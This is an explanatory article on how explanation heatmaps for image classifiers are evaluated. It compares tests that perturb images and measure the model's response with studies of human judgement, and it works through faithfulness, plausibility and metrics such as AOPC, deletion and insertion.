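# Should explanation heatmaps be judged by people or by the model's behaviour?

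## What heatmaps show and the two ways to judge them

An explanation heatmap gives each pixel or region of an input a score to show which parts drove a machine-learning model's output. Researchers also call it a saliency, relevance or attribution map. Most heatmaps explain image classifiers and usually appear as a transparent layer of colour over the original photograph, as Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) describe in *Explainable Deep Learning*. Engineers use heatmaps to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence, so they need a way to tell a good heatmap from a bad one. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, asked how to do this objectively and believed they were the first to ask. Two schools have since formed. Model-centred evaluation measures the model's own responses without human participants, while human-centred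 evaluation relies on people's opinions, understanding or performance.

An image classifier takes the colour values of an image's pixels and returns a number, called the class score, for each class it can recognise. The network in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) had 1,000 classes and was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. A last step usually converts the scores into probabilities, and the most probable class becomes the label. For one picture, Google's Inception network gave probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". These numbers don't show where in the picture the evidence for each class was. A heatmap method takes the image, the classifier and usually one chosen class, and computes a score for every pixel.

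In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the source of the guitar figures, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) also trained a deliberately bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

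Suppose there are two heatmaps for that mistake. The first colours the snow, which is accurate about the classifier but looks wrong because people don't recognise a wolf by the ground it stands on. The second colours the dog's muzzle and ears, where a person would look. It is misleading because anyone who believes it will expect the classifier to work on a wolf in a summer forest, where its output will be "husky".

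### How the main methods compute a heatmap

Some methods send a signal backwards through the network, from the class score to the pixels. The simplest uses gradients. Simonyan and colleagues reasoned that if the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would measure that pixel's importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but a weighted sum approximates it close to any one image, and the weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. One backward pass computes them all. The resulting map marks the pixels where a tiny change would move the "wolf" score most. Samek and colleagues point out that these are not quite the same as the pixels that support "wolf".

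*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes one rule of that backward pass. Many units in a network output zero whenever their input is negative. At each of these units, guided backpropagation sets the returning signal to zero if either the signal or the unit's original input is negative. The resulting pictures are sharper, but they no longer show a true gradient.

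Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the classifier's score and divides it among the pixels, working back layer by layer. In the basic rule from *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. A unit with a share of 12 that received contributions of 4, 3 and −1 passes back 8, 6 and −2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores sum to the classifier's output. Negative scores count as evidence against the class.

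Grad-CAM computes its heatmap at the network's last convolutional layer rather than at the pixels. This layer produces a stack of small grids, each recording where a learned pattern occurs in the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds up the weighted grids and discards negative values. In the networks the paper describes, each grid is 14 by 14 cells, which is fine enough to mark the snow as a region but too coarse to trace the dog's outline.

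Other methods alter the image and measure how the output changes. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slides a grey square across the image and records the probability of the correct class at each position. They wanted to know whether a classifier identifies the object or merely uses its surroundings, the same question the husky example raises. In one photograph, covering a Pomeranian's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the label changed to "tennis ball" because the picture also contained a ball.

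Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME in the paper with the husky. LIME cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random combinations of them and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, counting the versions nearest to the original most heavily, and keeps only a limited number of patches. The weights of these patches form the heatmap.

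### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

The snow map and the face map differ in faithfulness and plausibility, which everyday talk of a "good explanation" does not distinguish. Faithfulness is how accurately a heatmap represents what the model's output depends on. Plausibility is how well it matches what people think the evidence should be. The snow map is faithful but implausible, while the face map is plausible but unfaithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) made the same distinction for language models, where the counterpart of a heatmap highlights words. They warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they treat plausibility as persuasiveness, which an explanation can have regardless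 of whether the model is right or the explanation is faithful.

Faithfulness and plausibility often coincide. A classifier trained on wolves in every kind of landscape might well rely on the muzzle, and then a heatmap that highlights the face would be both faithful and plausible. Samek and colleagues report that, in their experience, heatmaps become more intuitive as classifiers become more accurate, but they add that this is not guaranteed. A classifier can also use evidence that people would not think to mark. A handwritten 3 differs from an 8 partly because it has no strokes on its left side, so a faithful heatmap may mark blank paper there. When a heatmap looks odd, for example because it highlights the snow, the picture alone does not show whether the classifier or the heatmap method is bad.

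A heatmap that highlights a face may look natural to a casual viewer even when the classifier is relying on the wrong features. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. It did well on held-out images from the same search but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which the researchers took as a sign that the classifier was sorting by gender. The training images supported this interpretation, since 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

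A third property is usefulness, which is how much a heatmap improves a person's performance on a stated task. Ribeiro and colleagues tested something close to this with 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. The students first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without heatmaps. Eight were correct, and the other two were the husky in snow and a wolf without snow that was classified as a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same images with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. This time three trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow. The shift is large, but the sample is small, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look even without heatmaps, which the study had no comparison group to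 test.

How useful a heatmap is depends on the stated task. The snow map helps people predict what the classifier will output for a new photograph, while the face map makes their predictions worse. But the face map is more helpful for finding the animal in a cluttered photograph, even though it is false about the classifier. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested heatmap methods with 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios and found that how much a given method helped varied widely between scenarios. A perfectly faithful explanation can also be useless. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that a fully faithful explanation would arguably be the entire description of the model, which for a deep network no one could take in.

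### Why there is no answer key

Grading a classifier is easy in principle, because someone can label the photographs and count the errors. Grading a heatmap for faithfulness would require a list of how much the output depended on each pixel, and no such list exists for a real model. Anyone with access to the network can inspect its weights, but there are millions of them and none is labelled as a reason. Even the makers of the husky classifier, who had rigged it themselves, had to run 60 more photographs to find out what rule it had learned, and they could state that rule only roughly, as "snow, or a light background at the bottom". That description doesn't specify how much each patch of snow contributed to the output.

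A deeper difficulty is that "depends on" has no single meaning. The classifier responds to light backgrounds in general, so its answer depends a great deal on the snow when the comparison is dark grass, but perhaps hardly at all when it is pale sand. Every heatmap method has such choices built into its formula, often unstated. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list these choices, including what counts as a feature's absence and what the image is compared with. They conclude that no method is free of assumptions, and that asking which of two differing maps is correct is usually an ill-posed question. Bach and colleagues met this problem in their own method. Requiring the scores to sum to the output allows many solutions, including a silly one in which every pixel of a positively classified image counts as evidence for the class.

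This matters in practice because the methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues. In that comparison, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering.

Researchers have no true answer to check heatmaps against, so they use substitutes. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps as their reference for faithfulness and measured how closely other methods matched them on 2,510 images. Grad-CAM reached a rank correlation of 0.254 and guided backpropagation 0.168. The researchers concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful, but this follows only if occlusion is itself faithful, and a correlation of 0.254 is weak. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation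 problem, in which different substitute measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

### Three levels of evaluation

The usual classification of the possible tests comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sorts evaluations of explanations in general, not only heatmaps, by who takes part and how close the task is to real work. The husky examples in this table are illustrations.

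| Level | Who takes part | Task | With the husky classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts | The real task, or part of it | Biologists sort wildlife photographs with and without heatmaps |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | A simplified task | Volunteers study a heatmap and predict the classifier's output |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A formal measure | A program greys out the marked pixels and records the fall in the "wolf" score |

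Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence because they measure performance on the system's intended task. For example, researchers would test a diagnostic tool by having doctors use it to diagnose. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much human-written explanations help with the same task. Such studies take time and expert labour. Human-grounded tests are cheaper and draw on a larger pool of participants. They include asking people which of two explanations is better, asking what would have to change for the model to give a different output, and forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output for an input. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) cites an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues as a good example of human-grounded testing. Functionally-grounded tests need no participants, so they suit early work and cases where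 experiments on people would be unethical.

Human-centred evaluation occupies the upper two levels. Asking people which heatmap they prefer measures plausibility, while forward simulation and diagnosis measure usefulness. Model-centred evaluation belongs to the functionally-grounded level and relies mainly on perturbation tests, which alter regions in the order a heatmap gives and record the model's response. Overlap measures, which are also common, are harder to classify. They score how far a heatmap coincides with a region that people have marked, such as the outline of the dog. A computer can calculate the score without human participants, but the measure applies a human standard, so it would rate the misleading face map highly and the accurate snow map poorly.

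The term for the lowest level has also changed meaning. For Doshi-Velez and Kim, a measure without people was a proxy for how well an explanation serves people, and they thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated that kind of model. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, uses the same term for tests of how well an explanation reflects the model, and places usefulness to people in the human-grounded level. A perturbation score that did not track human benefit would be a failed proxy in the older sense, but could still be a good measure of faithfulness in the newer one. Doshi-Velez and Kim insisted that the levels must inform each other, but left open which formal measures can stand in for which real applications.

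## The arguments for judging by the model and for judging by people

Suppose a heatmap method does well on tests that alter the pixels it marks and measure how the model's output changes, but people learn nothing from studying its heatmaps. Those who judge heatmaps by the model's behaviour would call the method good, while those who judge them by their use to people would call it a failure. Both verdicts follow from reasonable views of what a heatmap is for.

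### The case for testing against the model

The argument for judging heatmaps by the model's behaviour treats a heatmap as a statement about what the model's output depends on. A model may depend on things that no person would use as evidence, and people form their ideas of good evidence without looking at the model. So only the model's behaviour, not agreement with people, can show whether the statement is true.

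Samek and colleagues wrote that a heatmap "always represents the classifier's view" and need not match human intuition or focus on the object of interest. They used the classifier's output to judge heatmaps instead of imitating human judgement, which would have required modelling human attention and perception. They also noted that a random classifier has random heatmaps, and that a classifier that never saw a 3 in training can't have learned that the blank paper on the left side of a 3 matters. An ugly heatmap may therefore accurately represent a bad classifier. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of the field, passes on a similar warning that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" tests the model's accuracy but not the explanation's faithfulness.

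Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a classifier that labels a photograph "car" because of the road. An overlap measure based on a box around the car would give a low score to a heatmap that correctly marks the road. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues more generally that prior human knowledge is independent of the model, so a score based on it can penalise a correct heatmap whenever the model relies on textures or quirks of its training data.

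Another argument for judging by the model, made by Petsiuk and colleagues, is that keeping people out of the test is more objective and saves time and resources. A program can apply the same test to thousands of images and many models, and another laboratory can repeat the test. Samek and colleagues needed roughly 36 hours on a 20-core workstation to run two versions of their test on 5,040 images each. Recruiting people is slower, and they bring biases of their own. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, mention change blindness and a preference for ease of use over performance.

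Testing heatmaps with people can cost only slightly more than testing them against the model, though. Colin and colleagues paid each participant $1.40 for five to eight minutes and estimated that evaluating one heatmap method cost $50 per scenario. Studies with doctors or other experts cost more. Automated tests are repeatable, but their results can still be inaccurate if the program measures the wrong thing.

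This is a good argument against using human taste to measure faithfulness, but it doesn't establish which of the model's responses should count. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that highlighting features can mean either that the output depends on them or that they alone would be enough to produce it, and that the explanation's purpose has to determine which meaning applies.

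Samek and colleagues also bring in a human preference. They want heatmaps to have low complexity, meaning as sparse and non-random as possible, and they use the size of the compressed image file as one measure of this. Tidiness matters mainly because someone has to read the heatmap, and nothing about a classifier requires it. They acknowledge that the evidence for a class need not sit in one place, and a faithful heatmap of scattered evidence would be messy.

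### The case for testing with people

The human-centred argument begins with that reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) goes further, making usefulness to the user the ultimate goal of any explanation. On this view, a faithful heatmap that nobody can use has failed, and a test without people can't detect the failure. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) adds that almost all existing metrics measure how the marked pixels affect the model's score for a single class, but users may have other questions. An engineer looking at the husky in the snow may want to know why the model chose "wolf" over "husky", which a heatmap for "wolf" alone doesn't answer.

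Colin and colleagues describe a trade-off between an explanation's completeness and its understandability, which is how much of the highlighted pattern a user grasps. A list of all the classifier's parameters, which Selvaraju and colleagues also considered, is complete but unreadable. ResNet, a widely used image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to classify one image, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). People grasp a simple approximation at once, but it may mislead them. Colin and colleagues expect the most useful explanations to lie somewhere between these extremes, and they test people to find them. Gilpin and colleagues, who described the same trade-off earlier, would rather judge a method across the whole trade-off than at one point on it.

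The parameter example shows less about heatmaps than it seems to, because a list of parameters isn't a heatmap, and the snow map is as easy to read as the face map. Including more in an explanation can make it harder to understand, but that is separate from whether the included part is true. The snow map leaves out nearly everything about the classifier and is still accurate, so a designer doesn't always have to give up truth to gain clarity. The argument can still rest on the simpler premise that accuracy doesn't guarantee that a reader gains anything.

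When people judge explanations, an explanation can score well because it resembles their mistaken beliefs about the model. Publication makes this worse, because researchers copy the methods that scored best. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, separates descriptive explanations, which are as faithful as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. Herman suggests that researchers first build the most faithful explanation they can and score it automatically, and only then adapt it to its readers and test it on them. Gilpin and colleagues call it "fundamentally unethical" to use a simplified description to increase trust when users can't understand its limitations.

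### Why human judgement cannot measure faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people to judge whether a heatmap is faithful. People need a heatmap only if they don't already understand how the model reached its output, they argue, and without that understanding they can only judge whether the heatmap looks right, which is a judgement of plausibility.

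The same reasoning rules out evidence marked by annotators, who don't know how the model works either. Annotations are especially unhelpful when the model is wrong, and wrong outputs need explaining as much as right ones. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of several sheep in which a classifier detected a cow. There was no cow for an annotator to outline in advance, but their heatmap marked the one black sheep.

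The first half of the dilemma is a little too strong, since a person can know one fact about a model without understanding the rest. The makers of the husky classifier deliberately trained it to rely on snow, so they could fairly fault a heatmap that ignored the snow. But they would then be judging the heatmap by what they knew about the model, as Jacovi and Goldberg ask.

The argument for judging by the model does not exclude people from every test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list forward simulation as a way to measure how closely an explanation matches a model. In that test, participants predict the model's output, and their predictions are checked against the actual output rather than anyone's opinion.

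Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. They use five language models as observers instead of human participants. Eighteen language models explained their own outputs in writing, and these explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the observers' accuracy without explanations and perfect accuracy. Because the explanations were written, the figures don't carry over to heatmaps. By this definition, a prediction test belongs to both schools, because it needs an observer but not necessarily a human one.

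### Faithful or not, useful or not

Both schools would approve of the snow map because it is faithful and useful. Colin and colleagues found that people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps of a similar wolf and husky classifier predicted its outputs on new photographs better than people who had studied only the photographs and outputs. Both schools would reject the heatmaps given to a control group in that experiment. A program computed them from the photograph without using the classifier, so they were unfaithful, and the group predicted slightly worse than people who had no heatmaps.

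A faithful heatmap can be useless because it shows where the evidence is without showing what it is. Suppose a classifier confuses kit foxes with red foxes, and a heatmap correctly marks the ears. The reader still doesn't know whether the classifier responded to their size, shape or fur colour. Colin and colleagues suspect that this is why none of the six methods they tested helped people predict how a classifier would label these two species.

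*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* examines text classifiers in which one component selects a few words and a second component chooses the label from those words alone. Researchers commonly accept the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second component receives nothing else. But the first component could choose a label itself and encode it in the pattern of its selection, for example by picking words near the start of a text for one label and near the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. They trained a separate network to guess a classifier's label from the pattern alone, without the words. For one system, it guessed correctly on 69% of film reviews, where chance was 50%. The design allowed the second component to use the pattern, though this result doesn't prove that it did.

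Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system to illustrate the opposite case, a heatmap that is unfaithful but useful. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model works, but they can still help a user. If the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a user who always follows it scores 80. A user who follows it only when meaningful words are highlighted, and gets half of the other 20 right unaided, scores 90.

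### Does a heatmap have to be faithful to be useful?

A heatmap doesn't have to be faithful to help people get a task right. The punctuation heatmap in effect warns users that the model may be wrong, and Jacovi and Goldberg note that any correlation between how plausible the heatmaps look and how often the model is right will help users to some degree. Better decisions are therefore evidence that a heatmap helps people, but not that it is faithful. A plain warning would help just as much without giving a false account of the model.

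A heatmap must be somewhat faithful, though not perfectly so, to help people understand the model. A reader who believes the face map will predict the husky classifier's output badly. An unfaithful heatmap could still help people predict the output if its pattern gave away the predicted class, but they would learn nothing about what caused that output. Colin and colleagues guard against this by showing heatmaps during training but not during the test.

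A heatmap can also be wrong about one image and still lead people to a good general rule. The wheels and handlebar are typical evidence for "bicycle", but Samek and colleagues observe that in some photographs the classifier may rely on something else, such as the cyclist. A method that always marked the wheels would be unfaithful for those photographs, but its users could still predict the classifier's output well for most bicycles. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" because every explanation is an approximation that loses information, and they ask for measures of when a method is faithful enough for practical use.

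How accurately a heatmap must reflect the model depends on what people use it for. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* lists three uses: disputing a decision, debugging a model and taking its advice. For people taking advice, a heatmap might be useful enough if it warns them when the advice may be wrong, but a false heatmap would lead a developer to repair the wrong part of the model. Disputes require the most accuracy. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and the official interpretation, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, says those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A notice that named the wrong factors would break this rule even if it helped applicants improve their finances. It could also hide discrimination by citing a legitimate factor when the real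 one was a protected characteristic.

### Four kinds of human-centred test

"Human-centred" covers measurements that need quite different defences.

| What researchers measure | What would justify it | Where the justification fails |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions, such as trust or satisfaction | People's acceptance of the heatmap is itself a goal | People also accept misleading heatmaps |
| Agreement with annotations | The model uses the same evidence as people | The model uses roads, grass or snow |
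| Prediction of the model's output | Understanding a model means being able to predict it | The heatmap gives away the output but not the reason |
| Decisions on a real task | The heatmap exists to improve that task | People improve for reasons unrelated to what the heatmap says about the model |

People's opinions of an explanation are the weakest basis for any claim about it beyond whether they accept it. In *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. They also preferred a model with explanations to one without. Still, Kares and colleagues are right that only people can report their own trust and satisfaction, and a designer may have good reason to want both.

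Comparing heatmaps with human annotations is justified in fewer cases. It suits heatmaps meant to locate an object, and it can reveal that a model relies on the wrong evidence if the heatmap is already known to be faithful. Asking people to predict the model's output is arguably the best test of understanding. Colin and colleagues compare people's answers with the classifier's output, whether or not that output is correct, so the test doesn't assume what the classifier ought to use. Testing whether heatmaps help people make better decisions comes closest to measuring what most users want from them.

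### What would count against each side

The modest model-centred claim is that altering an image and recording the model's output measures a heatmap's faithfulness. This claim would be weaker if such a score favoured heatmaps known to be wrong, or if two such scores ranked the same heatmaps in opposite orders. User studies don't test this claim, but they do test the more ambitious one, that automatic scores can replace tests with people. That claim fails if methods with better scores don't help people more, and early results suggest they don't. Colin and colleagues found that better scores brought no such benefit, and in a study of 166 people by Kares and colleagues, the method with the best mathematical scores was not the one that most improved users' abilities.

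The modest case for judging heatmaps by people is that their benefit to people has to be measured in people. An automatic score that reliably predicted this benefit across tasks would make most user studies unnecessary. The more ambitious claim is that a heatmap that succeeds with people is a good explanation of the model. This claim would fail if people gained as much from heatmaps made without the model as from real ones. The 60% in *HIVE* is already a bad sign if success is measured by people's opinions. The claim has held up better in tests of how well people predict the model's output. In the two scenarios where Colin and colleagues found that real heatmaps helped, heatmaps made without the model gave little or no benefit.

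## Altering the highlighted regions and measuring the model's response

If snow led a classifier to label a husky "wolf", covering the snow should lower the "wolf" score, while covering the dog's face should make little difference. Perturbation tests measure such changes. The developers of layer-wise relevance propagation ran an early version, now called pixel flipping, on black-and-white images. They switched pixels to the opposite value in order of their heatmap scores. Samek and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs and whole regions, and called it region perturbation.

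### How the test works

A program carries out the test in five steps:

1. It records the class score for the intact image.
2. It ranks the image's regions by their scores in the heatmap.
3. It replaces the top-ranked region with something uninformative, such as grey or random colours, and records the class score again.
4. It leaves that region covered, replaces the next one, and continues for a fixed number of steps.
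5. It does the same for many images and averages the results.

A good heatmap puts the regions that matter most at the top, so the class score should fall steeply at the start. Samek and colleagues summarise the fall as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = average over images of ( 1 / (L + 1) ) × Σ ( f(x₀) − f(xₖ) ), for k = 0 to L

Here f(x₀) is the class score of the intact image, f(xₖ) is the score after k replacements, and L is the total number of replacements. The AOPC is the average drop in the score over all measurements, including the initial one, where the drop is zero. A higher AOPC is better.

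Suppose the husky photograph has three regions: snow, trees and the dog's face. The snow map ranks them snow, trees, face, and the face map ranks them face, snow, trees. With invented scores, the test might go like this:

| Step | Snow map covers | "Wolf" score | Face map covers | "Wolf" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 0.90 | nothing | 0.90 |
| 1 | snow | 0.50 | face | 0.85 |
| 2 | trees | 0.30 | snow | 0.45 |
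| 3 | face | 0.20 | trees | 0.20 |

The snow map has an AOPC of (0 + 0.40 + 0.60 + 0.70) / 4 = 0.425. The face map has an AOPC of (0 + 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.70) / 4 = 0.30, so the map that looks wrong to a person scores higher. Both curves start at 0.90 and end at 0.20 because the program eventually covers the same three regions, so the difference comes only from the order in which it covers them.

To tell whether 0.30 is a bad result, researchers compare it with the average score for covering the regions in random order. Suppose covering only the trees gives a score of 0.80, and covering the trees and the face gives 0.70. The average AOPC over all six possible orders is then 0.325, so the face map scores worse than chance.

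The number of steps also affects the result. If the program stopped after covering one region, the snow map would score 0.20 and the face map 0.025, an eightfold difference. After all three steps, the snow map's AOPC is only about 1.4 times the face map's. Researchers who care mainly about the top of the ranking therefore stop early or report the early steps separately. *Playing the network backward* (2026), for example, reports the area under the curve for the first 5% and first 20% of removals. Comparing AOPCs from two studies has little meaning if one used larger regions or more steps.

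### Which output to record

The husky photograph has a predicted label, "wolf", and a true label, "husky". Samek and colleagues recorded the score of the predicted label, which requires no human labels and works whether or not the classifier is right. Researchers can record the score of the true label instead, but then they need a heatmap for that label. Covering the snow would probably raise the "husky" score, so a program that used the "wolf" heatmap to choose what to cover but recorded the "husky" score would penalise an accurate heatmap.

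*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) tested both the true label and the label the classifier predicted, using 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. When the highest-ranked regions were removed first, the area under the curve was smaller for the true label with every heatmap method. A smaller area usually indicates a better heatmap, but a simpler explanation here is that the classifier had given the true label a low score from the start in the photographs it got wrong.

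Other researchers track accuracy over a whole test set instead of the class score. For example, they remove the most highlighted 10% of every image and count how many images the model still labels correctly. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) and *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) both use this approach. Accuracy is easy to understand but coarse, because it changes only when a different class gets the highest score. If every "wolf" score fell from 0.90 to 0.55, accuracy would not change.

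Accuracy can also move in the wrong direction. If covering the snow changed the answer from "wolf" to "husky", accuracy would rise, even though the heatmap had correctly found what the classifier relied on. This hardly matters for a classifier that is nearly always right, but it is a serious problem for an engineer investigating errors. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, avoided it by reporting the average fall in the score and the share of test runs in which the classifier's original answer changed.

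The class score can be either a probability or the raw score that is converted into one. Probabilities can stay close to 1 while a classifier loses much of its evidence, so *Playing the network backward* uses the raw scores.

### The experiment of Samek and colleagues

The 2015 experiment used 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. ILSVRC2012, part of ImageNet, mainly shows objects, while SUN397 and MIT Places show more cluttered scenes. At each step, the program replaced a 9-by-9-pixel square with random colours. After 100 steps, it had altered 15.7% of the image. The researchers ran each sequence ten times to even out the effect of the random colours.

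They compared a random order with three families of heatmap method: layer-wise relevance propagation, gradient maps, and deconvolution, an older technique that sends the output back through the network and discards negative signals along the way. Relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution came next and clearly beat the random order.

Gradient maps did better than a random order on MIT Places, at least in the early steps, but worse than random on SUN397, even though the same classifier processed both datasets. Samek and colleagues point out that the classifier was trained on MIT Places. They suggest that its output varies erratically on the less familiar SUN397 images, and that gradients pick up this local variation. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

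All five researchers had also helped to develop relevance propagation, the winning method, but they argue that the test doesn't favour it. The test assumes only that a good heatmap ranks pixels by their relevance, whereas relevance propagation is built on the rule that the pixel scores must sum to the classifier's output. They think the set-up put their method at a slight disadvantage, because they had designed it for classifiers in which an output of zero means maximum uncertainty, and the classifiers in the test didn't work that way. They also used other people's classifiers unchanged and did not tune their method's settings for the test.

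The reply answers the charge that the formula is biased, but the comparison was still somewhat uneven because gradient maps show how the score responds to tiny changes, while the test replaces whole squares with noise. The result is good evidence that relevance propagation finds regions whose destruction lowers the score, but weaker evidence that gradient maps fail at their own task.

AOPC also depends on the images and the network. In the same experiment, the methods' advantage over a random order was much larger for objects than for cluttered scenes, where there is evidence almost everywhere. In a smaller experiment, AOPC rose as a network became more accurate during training. A fair comparison of heatmap methods therefore has to use the same network and images.

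### Removing the bottom first and restoring the top first

Removing the most relevant regions first gives little information about the lower part of the ranking, especially if the test stops early. Many researchers therefore also run a second test that removes the least relevant regions first, where the score should stay high as long as possible. In the husky example, using the snow map, this test would cover the face and then the trees, and the "wolf" score would fall from 0.90 to 0.85 and then 0.70. Using the face map, it would cover the trees and then the snow, and the score would fall from 0.90 to 0.80 and then 0.30.

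*Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) describes a case in which the order of removal matters. Two methods did about equally well when the highest-scoring regions were removed first. However, the first method could give negative scores to a zebra that counted as evidence against the target class, while the second gave such areas small positive scores. Removing the lowest-scoring regions first covered the zebra early for the first method, and the model then recognised the target class better. The second method's error was too far down its ranking to show up in the usual test, which removes the highest-scoring regions first.

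Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two scores that most image researchers now use. For the deletion score, a program blacks out pixels from the highest-ranked to the lowest and computes the area under the class-score curve, where a smaller area is better. For the insertion score, the program starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. A larger area is better here, because it means that a few pixels were enough to bring the class score back.

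The deletion score is close to AOPC with the direction reversed, since the area under a curve shrinks as the area over it grows. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maess, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) also uses the area under the pixel-flipping curve.

Insertion would produce the same pictures as removing the least relevant regions first, but in the opposite order, if it started from the image where removal ends. The husky photograph would go from blank to snow alone (0.70), then snow and trees (0.85), then the full picture (0.90). *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) uses this link to treat insertion and deletion as one problem. However, its equation, in which one area equals 1 minus the other, fits removal that starts with the least relevant regions. It doesn't hold for the deletion score of Petsiuk and colleagues,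 which removes the most relevant pixels first.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because the early images in deletion are still close to the original photograph, while insertion begins with an image unlike anything the classifier normally receives.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced these scores together with a heatmap method, RISE. It covers an image with thousands of random masks and gives each pixel the average class score of the masked images in which that pixel stayed visible. On ImageNet, with a ResNet classifier, the results were:

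| Heatmap method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding grey square | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

Once again, the same people designed the test and the winning method. RISE resembles its test even more closely than relevance propagation did, since both RISE and the deletion test darken pixels and record the class score. It isn't surprising, then, that RISE predicts the effects of darkening well. The result would be more impressive if it also held for very different ways of removing pixels.

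### Whether a region is needed or enough

Researchers who work with text often use two simpler measures. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define them for a set of words that an explanation has marked:

- Comprehensiveness is the class score for the full text minus the score after removing the marked words.
- Sufficiency is the class score for the full text minus the score for the marked words alone.

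High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model needed the marked words. Confusingly, low sufficiency is also good, because it means the marked words alone were enough to reproduce the original score.

The same measures work for regions of an image. In the husky example, the snow has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. The face has a comprehensiveness of 0.05 and a sufficiency of 0.60. The snow is the better explanation on both measures.

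When an explanation scores every word instead of choosing a set, someone has to decide how many of the top-scoring words to remove. DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They also described a version with a single cut-off, equal to the average number of words that people had marked. In that version, people's markings affect how many words are removed, but the model's response still determines the score.

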